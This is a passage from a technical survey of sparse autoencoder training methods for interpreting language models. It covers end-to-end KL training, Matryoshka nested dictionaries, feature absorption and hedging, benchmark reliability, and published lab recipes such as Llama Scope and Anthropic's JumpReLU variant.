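where the sum covers all possible next tokens. Suppose the model originally gives "king" 80% and "queen" 20%, and with the SAE it gives them 60% and 40%. The KL divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. Weighting the logarithms by q instead gives about 0.10. Both versions are zero only when the predictions match exactly.

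The first training objective adds the usual L1 penalty on the latent strengths f:

L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁

Here φ is the sparsity coefficient λ divided by the number of entries in x, which is 768 for GPT-2 Small. The objective has no term for reconstruction error. The SAE is trained to match the model's original predictions, not the true next token, so making the model better at predicting text doesn't lower the loss. In the gated SAE experiments, such an improvement had produced a misleading score of 121% loss recovered at one site.

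The researchers saw a risk in this objective. An SAE might find a vector that makes later layers do something different from usual and still arrive at the same predictions, for instance by exploiting an operation that the model normally uses for another purpose. Anyone studying its latents would then learn about a computation that the model doesn't perform. They therefore tested a second objective, which also compares the activations at every later layer with the originals:

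L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁ + β/(n − l) × Σ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

The SAE sits at layer l of a model with n layers. The sum covers the later layers k, where aₖ is the original activation and âₖ is the activation with the SAE in place. β sets the weight of this downstream term. The team left out the error at layer l so that the SAE could still discard whatever the later layers don't use. They acknowledged that the extra term might also bring back some less important latents.

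In *Codebook Features* (2023), Alex Tamkin and colleagues had already trained a similar kind of sparse dictionary end to end, but they had to train the language model along with it to get adequate performance. Braun and colleagues showed that an SAE can be trained this way without changing the language model, which matters if the aim is to explain a model as it is.

### Results on GPT-2 Small

The main experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 Small at three layers. Each SAE started with 46,080 latents and trained on 400,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. The ordinary SAEs used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, as in the 2023 version. For each layer, the team picked one SAE of each type so that the loss increases were similar:

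| Layer | Training | L0 | Live latents | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | End-to-end with downstream term | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end with downstream term | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |
| 10 | Ordinary | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
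| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | End-to-end with downstream term | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, the end-to-end SAE raised the model's loss by the same amount as the ordinary SAE with 40% as many active latents. The downstream variant needed 53% as many and raised the loss slightly less. Without any SAE, the model's loss on this text is 3.139. At any equal L0 (the average number of active latents) between 50 and 300, both new versions raised the loss at layer 6 by less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE did. The advantage looks smaller at layer 10, where an ordinary SAE with an L0 of 74.9 raised the loss by 0.202 and an end-to-end SAE with an L0 of 62.3 raised it by 0.131.

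The team chose its training settings to suit the ordinary SAEs and reused most of them for the new ones, which makes the comparison fairer than most in this field. Giving the ordinary SAEs larger dictionaries and twice the training data did not noticeably improve them. The paper does not compare the new SAEs with gated SAEs, and OpenAI had not yet published its TopK SAEs for language models, so the results show only that end-to-end training outperforms the ordinary design, which has the most shrinkage.

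Layer 10 of GPT-2 Small gives an example of what the ordinary SAE had been learning. Activations there vary most along one direction, which takes extreme values at the first token of a text. At other positions its exact value hardly matters. When the researchers replaced it with the value from a different text, the model's predictions changed less than for any of the 29 other directions tested. The ordinary SAE still reproduced this direction accurately everywhere, and it had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from it. The downstream variant had 2 latents in that region, and it reproduced the direction almost perfectly at the first token but poorly at other positions.

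End-to-end training also seemed to reduce feature splitting. At layer 6, the ordinary SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "step-by-step", while in the same region the downstream variant had latents that responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts. In another region, however, where latents mostly responded to markers and line breaks that begin a new text, the downstream variant had 48 latents and the ordinary SAE had 2.

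The team used automated scoring to compare the interpretability of about 200 latents from each SAE and found no loss in the downstream SAEs. Downstream and ordinary SAEs with a similar L0 scored about the same. Among SAEs with similar loss increases, the downstream latents scored 0.08 higher at layer 2, 0.10 higher at layer 6, and about the same at layer 10. These tests used examples on which the latents fire strongly, so they give little information about weak activations. The team reported no automated interpretability scores for the version without the downstream term.

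### The same predictions by another route

The plain end-to-end SAE matched the ordinary one on the loss increase, but the activations at every later layer were much further from the originals, confirming the risk that had prompted the second objective. With the downstream term, the error in the later layers was almost the same as the ordinary SAE's.

Plain end-to-end SAEs were also unstable. Two of them trained from different random starting points learned quite different directions, even though their L0 and loss increase were nearly the same. Two ordinary SAEs trained from different starting points learned similar directions, as did two SAEs with the downstream term. Many different dictionaries can therefore lead GPT-2 Small to the same predictions, so matching the predictions is not enough to identify the directions the model uses or to choose which dictionary to interpret.

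End-to-end training also shortened the copies. GPT-2 Small rescales the residual stream before each block reads it, so a short vector can have much the same effect as a long one, and the plain end-to-end objective doesn't stop the L1 penalty from shortening the SAE's output. At layer 6, excluding the first token, the copies averaged 31% of the original length, compared with 56% for the downstream variant and 92% for the ordinary SAE. Rescaling the copies before measuring their error narrowed the error gap in the later layers, but the overall pattern remained. Shrinkage can therefore harm end-to-end SAEs less than ordinary L1 SAEs, so part of their advantage may overlap with that of the gated and TopK designs, which remove shrinkage.

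### The cost of running the whole model

End-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as ordinary ones. On a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor, training at layer 2 took 3 hours 45 minutes for the ordinary SAE and 12 hours 24 minutes for the plain end-to-end SAE. At layer 10, training took 5 hours 19 minutes and 10 hours 12 minutes, respectively. The ratio is higher for early layers because more of the model remains to run after the SAE. Adding the downstream term increased training time by only a few minutes.

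These figures come from a small language model paired with a fairly large SAE. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025), Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, worked out how the cost grows in other settings. Suppose a group wants six SAEs for the middle layer of a model. With ordinary training, it runs the first half of the model once, saves the activations, and trains all six SAEs on them. End-to-end training adds three costs:

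- Each step needs two forward passes and a backward pass through the language model, which Karvonen counts as four times the compute of one forward pass.
- The passes must go through the whole model instead of stopping halfway, which doubles the cost.
- The group must repeat all this for each of the six SAEs.

Together, these factors multiply the computation needed to run the language model by up to 48. Total training time increases by less, because it also includes the SAE's own computations, and the increase depends on the SAE's size relative to the model. It is still a serious obstacle for a project like Gemma Scope, for which Google DeepMind saved activations to disk and trained hundreds of SAEs.

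The method also rules out shuffling. Ordinary training improves results by mixing activations from many texts into each batch, but an end-to-end SAE has to process whole passages. Karvonen attributed the method's limited uptake to the amount of computation it requires, though Google DeepMind later used it in Gemma Scope 2.

In January 2025, Chen, Engels and Tegmark instead adjusted the language model to suit the SAE. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, they kept a finished SAE fixed and trained small additions to the model's weights, called low-rank adapters, to reduce the KL divergence. This takes much less compute than full end-to-end training, but it changes the model that researchers wanted to explain.

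### Karvonen's short fine-tune

Karvonen proposed training an SAE in the ordinary way and switching to a mixed objective for only the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5% to 10% of a typical training run. Braun and colleagues had already suggested using ordinary SAEs as starting points, because the directions learned by their downstream variant were fairly similar to those of ordinary SAEs. Karvonen's objective for the last stage is

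L = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

where α is the reconstruction error divided by the KL divergence, recalculated for every batch. If the reconstruction error is 2.0 and the KL divergence is 0.02, α is 100 and the total is ½ (2.0 + 2.0) = 2.0, the same as the reconstruction error alone. Sparsity penalties and other terms that a researcher has already tuned therefore keep their relative weight. Choosing a fixed weight by hand is harder. In Karvonen's runs the reconstruction error was between 50 and 1,000 times the KL divergence, and Braun and colleagues had needed a β of 2.5 for layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 for layer 10. Karvonen also lowered the learning rate steadily to zero during the fine-tune, which he found important.

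To compare this with full end-to-end training, Karvonen trained TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B for 500 million tokens. One set used the mixed objective throughout, and the other used it for only the last 5% of the tokens. With k set to 40, 80 or 160, the short fine-tune matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time. With k = 20 it did worse and had not finished converging, so very sparse SAEs may need a longer fine-tune. With k = 160, ordinary training alone was about as good as full end-to-end training, perhaps because reconstruction is an adequate goal when many latents can be active. Karvonen did not stop the model's forward pass early in the ordinary phase or share its activations between SAEs. He estimated that with these measures the time saved could easily exceed 90%.

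The fine-tune generally reduced the loss increase by 20% to 50%. Adding a simple linear layer after the SAE achieved about 60% of that reduction, and changing the SAE's weights along only two directions per matrix achieved more than half. Combining these corrections with the fine-tune added little. Karvonen concluded that ordinary SAEs share an error that is easy to correct, although he did not identify the error.

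Such small corrections close much of the gap, which suggests that ordinary training finds mostly usable latents and combines them slightly wrongly. Braun and colleagues had concluded that ordinary SAEs capture structure in the data that the model doesn't rely on, in which case the fix should involve replacing many latents. However, the two sets of experiments used different models and designs, and a modern TopK SAE may need less correction than the L1 SAEs that Braun and colleagues tested.

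Karvonen's mixed objective also differs from both of theirs because it includes the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer. Braun and colleagues left this term out but mentioned that adding it might help. Without it, fine-tuning on the KL divergence alone gave Karvonen almost the same predictions but much worse reconstructions of the activations.

### Optimising the measure

End-to-end training optimises something very close to the loss increase, which researchers had been using to judge SAEs. Braun and colleagues anticipated the objection from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They replied that interpretability researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's behaviour, so optimising for that directly makes sense. This is a good defence of the target, but a low loss increase then mainly shows that training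 worked, and evidence that the latents are good has to come from elsewhere. The same applies to the later-layer errors once the downstream term includes them. Braun and colleagues' most informative tests were therefore the comparisons across random seeds and the interpretability scores.

In their June 2024 paper, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI credited Braun and colleagues with the objection to reconstruction error and the proposal to train on the KL divergence. They trained their own SAEs on reconstruction and used the KL divergence only for evaluation. Among SAEs that differed only in size, it fell smoothly as reconstruction error fell, so more accurate reconstructions reliably led to better predictions. This relation did not always hold when they changed k after training. The paper reports no fine-tuning on the KL divergence. Its closest experiment is a shrinkage test that adjusted only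 the strengths of the active latents, which reduced both the reconstruction error and the damage to predictions. They credited that procedure to three older methods: k-SVD, the relaxed lasso and an iterative thresholding algorithm.

Karvonen ran the *SAEBench* tests as a more independent check. Full end-to-end SAEs increased loss about as much as his fine-tuned SAEs, but did notably worse on four tests. One measures feature absorption. Another, RAVEL, tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as which country a city is in, without altering related facts, such as the language people speak there. The other two test whether removing selected latents removes one concept without affecting others.

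The short fine-tune, run for 15 million tokens on existing ReLU SAEs, substantially improved their RAVEL scores and how well single latents identified known concepts, but it made a misleading cue harder to remove from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less, and for them the cue became easier to remove while RAVEL scores fell. Karvonen suggested that ReLU SAEs had more room to improve because of their shrinkage.

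He offered two explanations for the poor scores of full end-to-end training. The first was the lack of shuffling, since he trained on one passage of 1,024 tokens at a time and neighbouring tokens resemble each other. He later fine-tuned with 32 passages per batch instead of 2 and saw only minor differences, which weakens this explanation, at least for short fine-tunes. The second was that the tests favour tidy, separate concepts, while the model's own representations may be more tangled. In that case, an end-to-end SAE could be more faithful to the model and still score worse. Neither Karvonen nor Braun and colleagues ran an experiment that could distinguish a more faithful SAE from one that reaches the same predictions in a different way.

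## Matryoshka training, nested dictionaries developed largely outside the labs

In Karvonen's tests, end-to-end SAEs did badly on feature absorption. Ordinary SAEs also have this problem, and it gets worse as the dictionary grows. Matryoshka training is an attempt to fix it. The method trains several dictionaries of increasing size inside one SAE, each containing all the smaller ones like a Russian nesting doll, and makes each reconstruct the activation vector on its own. Two groups described it independently in December 2024, and some of their members published a joint paper in March 2025.

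### Why a larger dictionary can be worse

A larger dictionary lowers reconstruction error, but many of its extra latents represent concepts that a smaller one already has. Leask et al. (2024), in *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, identified the novel latents in a larger SAE by checking how closely each latent's direction matched one in a smaller SAE. Leask and others later found that only a third of the latents in an SAE of twice the size represented new concepts.

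Feature splitting can leave a dictionary with separate latents for full stops, question marks and commas but none for punctuation marks in general. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but doesn't activate on some of the cases it should cover. In feature composition, independent concepts that occur together share one latent, such as a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate ones for "red" and "triangle".

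Nabeshima (2024), in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, followed one concept through SAEs of increasing size, trained on a four-layer language model that had learned from simple children's stories in the TinyStories dataset. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. An SAE with 1,000 latents has a nearly identical latent, but it often doesn't fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which now have latents of their own. In an ordinary SAE with 25,000 latents, the closest match fires only on variants of "she", so someone reading that SAE's active latents could not tell that the model treats Lily as a female name.

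The sparsity objective rewards this. Suppose the model marks female words with a direction p and the name Lily with a further direction c, where both have length 1 and are at right angles. The activation vector is p for "she" and p + c for "Lily". An SAE with two latents can copy both vectors exactly in two ways:

- The latents point along p and c. Both fire on "Lily".
- The latents point along p and p + c. Only the second fires on "Lily", because its direction already includes the female part.

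The second SAE uses one fewer active latent whenever "Lily" appears. Its L1 penalty is also lower, because one latent of strength √2 (about 1.4) replaces two of strength 1. The encoder can keep the female latent inactive on "Lily" just by taking the input's dot product with p − c, which is 1 for "she" and 0 for "Lily".

### A loss for every nested dictionary

A Matryoshka SAE has the usual encoder and decoder, but its latents have an order. For several sizes m, training measures how well the first m latents reconstruct the input without the others:

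x̂ₘ = f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ + b

L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + the AuxK term for dead latents

Here dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and the sum runs over the chosen sizes, up to the whole dictionary. The first latents therefore appear in every term, while the last appear only in the term for the whole dictionary.

In the two-latent example, let the female latent come first and let m be 1 and then 2. When m = 2, both SAEs copy "Lily" perfectly. When m = 1, only the female latent is available. If it fires, the copy is p and the squared error is 1. If it is silent, the copy is zero and the error is 2. Adding a penalty of λ for each active latent at each size gives these totals for a "Lily" token:

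| Female latent on "Lily" | Ordinary loss | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | 2λ | 1 + 3λ |
| Silent | λ | 2 + λ |

For Lily, the ordinary loss is always lower when the female latent stays silent, but the nested loss is lower when it fires, as long as λ is below 0.5. The Lily latent can then stop including p, because the female latent already supplies it.

A commenter asked whether training could apply the nested losses only to the latents that fire on each input. One of the method's inventors replied that this would not prevent absorption, because once the female latent had stopped firing on "Lily", it would no longer have to help reconstruct that token.

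The loss protects a general latent only from latents outside the smallest nested dictionary that contains it. If the female and Lily latents fall between the same two sizes, every term in the loss contains both or neither, and absorption can still occur. Nabeshima tried to limit this by drawing nine new sizes at random for every batch and adding the whole dictionary as a tenth.

### Two posts a week apart

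The name and the nested loss come from Matryoshka Representation Learning, which Kusupati and colleagues published in 2022. Their method trains embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent data such as images or text. It adds up the losses of several shortened versions of each embedding so that the first entries are useful on their own. Nabeshima also credited nested dropout, a 2014 method by Rippel, Gelbart and Adams.

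Nabeshima posted first. Bussmann commented that he had been working on something very similar, would publish it the following week, and would be interested in collaborating, and Nabeshima suggested a call. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) then described their own version in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, noted that the two groups had chosen the same name, and thanked Tom White for first suggesting that Matryoshka representations might suit SAEs.

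Three months later, Bussmann, Nabeshima, Karvonen and Nanda published *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, which appeared at the ICML conference that summer. A coin flip decided the order of the first two authors. The preprint gives no affiliations. Bussmann and Karvonen were independent researchers, and Nabeshima's post mentions funding from Lightspeed Grants but no employer. Nanda, the one lab employee among the four, worked at Google DeepMind and again acted as a mentor through MATS, which lists the paper as alumni research.

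### Toy concepts, children's stories and Gemma 2 2B

The joint paper starts with artificial data whose true concepts are known. The researchers arranged 20 concepts in a tree, so that a child concept could appear only when its parent did, and trained SAEs with 20 latents. Parent latents stopped firing when their children fired in the ordinary SAE, but kept firing in the Matryoshka SAE, whose latent directions nearly matched the true ones. Nabeshima had reported that this worked in most but not all training runs, because a latent sometimes got stuck.

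On the TinyStories model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had one latent whose activity correlated at 0.98 with the female-words latent from the 300-latent SAE, as well as separate latents for Lily and Sue. Nabeshima still found some apparent absorption, though less than in ordinary SAEs, and noticed that the weaker activations sometimes seemed harder to interpret.

The largest test used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs had 65,536 latents, with nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and used BatchTopK to select active latents. The team compared them with six other designs on the same data. To measure absorption, they looked for tokens on which the latent for the token's first letter failed to fire and a latent for that specific token stood in for it. At an L0 of 40, the results against BatchTopK were:

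| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the SAE reproduces. Some drop in it was inevitable, because the nested loss discourages absorption, which is an efficient way to use fewer active latents. At higher values of L0, both designs damaged the language model's predictions by about the same amount. The earlier experiment by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, on layer 8 with 36,864 latents, found a similar difference in absorption, about 0.03 for the nested design and 0.29 for the other.

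To measure composition, the team trained a small second SAE on the directions of each original SAE. The better the second SAE can rebuild those directions from a few shared parts, the more the original latents overlap. It explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions.

The evidence on usefulness is more mixed. The joint paper includes 35 classification tasks much like OpenAI's, in which a simple classifier uses only a few latents. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every L0 and did best overall when L0 was low. In December, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda had found no improvement on this kind of test and weren't sure how to interpret the results. Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs had about equal automated interpretability scores. On small models trained to play chess and Othello, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than the alternatives, and worse at high L0.

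The clearest gains, after those on absorption, were in removing concepts. In one test, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which every nurse is a woman, then switch off the latents linked to gender and check whether the classifier identifies the profession correctly. In the other, they switch off the latents for one class and check that classifiers for other classes still work. Matryoshka SAEs scored well above all six alternatives on both tests. Their scores also held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of the other designs often fell.

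Training with five nested dictionaries takes about 50% longer. Giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss improved predictions but increased absorption. Blocking the larger dictionaries' losses from changing the earlier latents reduced absorption at low L0 but worsened the classification and concept-removal scores.

### When the general latent mixes in its special cases

The argument for nested dictionaries depends on a small dictionary learning a clean version of the general concept. A commenter on Nabeshima's post tested this with a parent concept and two children, and found that an SAE with a single latent learned the parent's direction with some of each child's direction mixed in. In May 2025, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave this problem its name in *Feature Hedging*.

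In the earlier example of p and c, if one female word in five is "Lily", a single latent along p reconstructs the other words perfectly but leaves a squared error of 1 on "Lily", for an average of 0.20. Tilting its direction to about four parts p and one part c lowers the average to about 0.15. An SAE trained on data with these proportions learned a latent with roughly this mixture. Raising the L1 penalty does not prevent the tilt, because the tilted latent fires on the same tokens as the untilted one.

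Absorption comes from the sparsity objective and worsens in wide dictionaries, while hedging comes from the reconstruction error and worsens in narrow ones. To measure hedging on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536. The smallest dictionary in the joint paper's SAE has only 2,048 latents, so its general latents probably contain a good deal of their special cases.

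Hedging adds some of the child concept to the parent latent's encoder, and absorption subtracts some. The three researchers proposed weighting each nested dictionary separately so that these errors cancel. On artificial data with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B they gave each of five dictionaries 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest counted about a third as much as the largest. Averaged over ten training runs, this beat both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on classification, feature splitting and one concept-removal test, while keeping absorption low. On the other concept-removal test, heavier weights on the small dictionaries worked better, which the researchers could not explain. They also showed that no single weight cancels both errors for every concept.

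One reply in the December discussion disputed that the mixture was a mistake. It considered a parent whose two children each appear 40% of the time that the parent does. The parent then occurs alone in only a fifth of cases, and a latent meaning "any of these" would naturally point somewhat towards the children. The critic of the mixture answered that an SAE should recover the true concepts at least in toy examples, or its results on real models would be hard to trust. This dispute is about what an SAE should learn, so better measurements alone may not settle it.

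The same discussion covered which concept a small dictionary learns first. Suppose a parent concept has strength 2 and appears on 30% of tokens, and its child has strength 10 and appears on 15%. Leaving out the parent adds an average squared error of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, while leaving out the child adds 0.15 × 100 = 15. The first latent would probably represent the child and include the parent's direction too. The theoretical argument about Matryoshka training in *HiPACE* (2026) likewise depends on the added assumption that the smallest dictionary learns the parent. Nobody has established how often this assumption fails in a real language model.

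### Matching pursuit, a rival approach to hierarchy

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, argued that changing the loss is not enough and that the encoder itself has to change. Their matching-pursuit SAE, developed by researchers at institutions including EPFL and Harvard, chooses latents one at a time:

1. Find the direction that best matches the activation vector.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution.
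3. Find the direction that best matches what remains, and repeat.

The matching-pursuit SAE suits hierarchies in which parent and child concepts point in unrelated directions but sibling concepts resemble one another. On artificial data with that structure, it preserved the relations between concepts, while ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs distorted them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included both designs in *SynthSAEBench* (2026). Their artificial data has 16,384 known concepts, most arranged in trees, and each SAE had 4,096 latents. Matching pursuit reconstructed the data best, but its latents matched the true concepts poorly. When they packed the same concepts into fewer dimensions, so that the concepts' directions overlapped more, matching pursuit's reconstruction improved while its latents matched the concepts even less well. They concluded that matching pursuit's more flexible encoder exploits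 accidental overlaps between directions.

Matryoshka SAEs showed the opposite pattern, with poor reconstruction but the best latents. The researchers treated each latent as a detector for its closest concept and scored it by F1, which combines the share of true cases a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Matryoshka SAEs reached at best about 0.88 out of 1. This result is useful support because it comes from two of the researchers who had identified hedging. Classifiers trained on labelled examples scored 0.97, so there is still a good deal of room for improvement.

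This only partly answers Costa, Fel and colleagues, whose case for matching pursuit depends on sibling concepts having similar directions. In *SynthSAEBench*, even sibling concepts have nearly unrelated directions. Which kind of data is closer to a real language model is still an open question.

### Doubts about the concept-removal scores

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found serious faults in the two concept-removal tests behind one of the main claims for Matryoshka SAEs. He ran each test five times on the same SAE. With 50 latents switched off, the test of separate classes gave an average score of 0.094, but two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. With 500 latents switched off, scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained for longer. On artificial data, the biased-classifier test could give better scores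 to SAEs whose latents were further from the truth. He recommended that researchers stop judging SAEs with either test.

He also trained Matryoshka SAEs with one to four nested dictionaries, three times each. On most measures, chance differences between training runs were larger than the differences between the versions. The joint paper's choice of five dictionaries over three rested partly on one of these concept-removal tests, so it has weak support. The audit did not cover the absorption score, so that score's drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is still the strongest evidence for the method, though it measures one specific fault and not general quality.

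### Use by outside researchers

Other researchers were testing the design within five months. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) compared nested training with training an ordinary SAE and keeping only its most important latents, which takes less compute. Yu and Olson also used nested training for their protein SAEs, and Google DeepMind adopted it for Gemma Scope 2.

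*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies Matryoshka SAEs to a recommender system trained on users' interactions with items, to see whether its internal representations also contain broad and narrow concepts. The paper describes the nested loss as preventing absorption, but in language models it greatly reduces absorption without eliminating it.

Others have tried to build on the design. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for a way to keep useful general latents stable, since two training runs may not learn the same ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) addresses the lack of recorded links between general and specific latents. The order of a Matryoshka dictionary shows roughly how general a latent is, but not that the Lily latent belongs under the one for female words. Nabeshima had to work out such links afterwards by checking which latents fired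 on the same tokens.

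## The training recipes that labs and open projects later published

The inventors of each design ran most of the comparisons that favoured it. Later recipes are better evidence of which designs other people trust, because a group that trains hundreds of SAEs, or relies on one SAE for its own safety research, has to commit to a design. Between October 2024 and December 2025, researchers in Shanghai and at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described the designs they had chosen. OpenAI kept its own design almost unchanged, while the others combined parts of designs from several organisations.

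### Llama Scope, an open set from Shanghai

In October 2024, four months after OpenAI published TopK, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) described 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model. Eleven of the twelve authors list Fudan University, and some of them also list the Shanghai Innovation Institute or the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Each of the model's 32 layers has SAEs for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, plus transcoders, which imitate what the MLP computes. Each of these four types comes in two sizes, with about 32,000 and about 128,000 latents.

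The team started from OpenAI's TopK because it lets researchers set L0 in advance, and made four changes.

First, the Shanghai team ranked latents by their score times the length of their direction. Suppose k = 1, and one latent has a score of 3 and a direction of length 0.5, while another has a score of 2 and a direction of length 1. OpenAI's rule would keep the first because its score is higher, although it adds only 1.5 to the copy. The Shanghai rule keeps the second, which adds 2. The team took the idea from Anthropic's length-weighted penalty. With this ranking, they no longer had to reset every direction to length one after each training step, which they suspected had made training less efficient.

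Second, k starts at 4,096, the number of entries in the activation vector, and falls to 50 over the first 10% of training. With a fixed k, some latents did not activate until halfway through training. In 2013, Makhzani and Frey had lowered k during training for much the same reason.

Third, the team dropped OpenAI's AuxK loss because it rarely had trouble with dead latents. The team considered a dictionary healthy if about 10% of its latents did not fire in 100,000 tokens. OpenAI counted a latent as dead only after 10 million tokens without firing, so the 10% can't be compared with the 7% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

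Finally, after training, the team replaced the ranking with a threshold that lets 50 latents through on average. This turns a TopK SAE into a JumpReLU SAE, in which a strong latent can no longer displace a weaker one. They credited this step to Anthropic. Bussmann had described the same conversion for BatchTopK that July.

Llama Scope compared its version of TopK with ordinary ReLU SAEs on the residual stream at three layers. TopK cut L0 from around 150 to 50 while matching or improving both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 768 latents from the two kinds of SAE for how consistent their strongest activations were, and its ratings did not differ significantly between the two. The team judged that about 10% of latents made no sense. The two kinds of SAE also learned similar directions, far more so than chance would produce. This fits Google DeepMind's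 evidence that the newer designs improve mainly in which latents they select. Llama Scope shows that TopK was good enough to build on, but the team did not compare its version with gated or JumpReLU training, so TopK may not have been the best choice available.

He and colleagues also tested the SAEs on longer documents and on the version of Llama that Meta tuned to follow instructions. They had trained the SAEs on passages of 1,024 tokens. On documents of 8,192 tokens, L0 rose from 50 to 55 and the error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. The SAEs also worked on the tuned model. At layer 15, inserting an SAE raised the base model's loss by 0.162 and the tuned model's by 0.090, though the researchers warned that the tuned model may tolerate disturbance better.

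### Anthropic combines a borrowed threshold with its own penalty

In January 2025, six researchers at Anthropic described the company's current way of training SAEs. They hoped it would be "a useful starting point for external groups training sparse autoencoders". They credited Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind for the JumpReLU technique, which that lab had published six months earlier. The remaining parts are mostly Anthropic's own:

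L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λₛ Σ tanh(c fᵢ‖dᵢ‖) + λₚ Σ ReLU(θᵢ − fᵢ)‖dᵢ‖

Here fᵢ is the strength of latent i, θᵢ is its threshold, and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of its direction. The team set c to 4 and λₚ to 0.000003. It recommended a λₛ of around 10 in one place and 20 in another.

The second term is the tanh penalty that the team tried and dropped in early 2024 because it produced too many latents that fired often and were hard to interpret. With c = 4, a latent whose strength times length is 0.1 adds 0.38 λₛ to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.96 λₛ, and anything above 1 adds almost λₛ. Except for the weakest latents, the penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active latents, like Google DeepMind's L0 penalty.

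For example, if a single latent has a direction of length one, leaving it off adds x² to the loss, where x is its true strength, and switching it on adds about λₛ. With λₛ = 20, using the latent lowers the loss only if its strength exceeds about 4.5. At that strength the tanh curve is flat, so the penalty does not shrink the latent's output.

Google DeepMind's penalty could change only the thresholds. Anthropic lets the penalty's gradient reach every parameter, so the penalty can turn off a weak latent by lowering its score or shortening its direction vector, as well as by raising its threshold.

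Anthropic also used a much wider window around each threshold for estimating its slope. Its window has a width of 2, compared with 0.001 at Google DeepMind, but the labs scale their activation vectors differently. For vectors with 4,096 entries, the average length is 64 at Anthropic and about 1 at Google DeepMind. On Google DeepMind's scale, Anthropic's window is therefore roughly 0.03 wide, still about 30 times as wide as Google DeepMind's. Wide windows bias the estimates, and the Anthropic team did not explain its choice.

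The third term of the loss, which the team calls the pre-act loss, revives latents that have stopped firing. It penalises a silent latent in proportion to how far it falls short of its threshold. The published formula uses f, which is zero for every silent latent, so it would mainly lower the threshold. The name suggests that the team meant the pre-activation, in which case the term would also raise that value. Either way, the latent becomes more likely to fire. The coefficient has to be tiny because the penalty applies on almost every token. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens is penalised on the other 99,999. The team found the term "extremely helpful" against dead latents. It does the same job as OpenAI's AuxK but doesn't train dead latents to reconstruct the error.

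The starting values also matter for dead latents. The team set each latent's offset so that about 10,000 latents would initially be active on each token, whatever the dictionary size. In a dictionary of one million, each latent therefore initially fired on about 1% of tokens. The sparsity penalty started at zero and increased linearly until the last training step.

The recipe is clear evidence that the design was used, since the team presented it as its working set-up for both SAEs and crosscoders. It is weaker evidence that the design is good, because the team wrote that it had not extensively tested its decisions one by one, and it published no interpretability scores or comparisons with other designs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's later results with the recipe on artificial data provide some outside support.

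In its June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic still called SAEs a valuable tool for characterising safety behaviours in its models, and mentioned using them in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests. In the same update, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson of Anthropic's fellows programme introduced turn-averaged SAEs to reduce the number of latents that someone has to read. An SAE normally activates a set of latents on every token, so a long conversation produces thousands or millions of activations, many of them about syntax. The fellows averaged the residual stream over everything one speaker says in a turn and trained an SAE on the averages.

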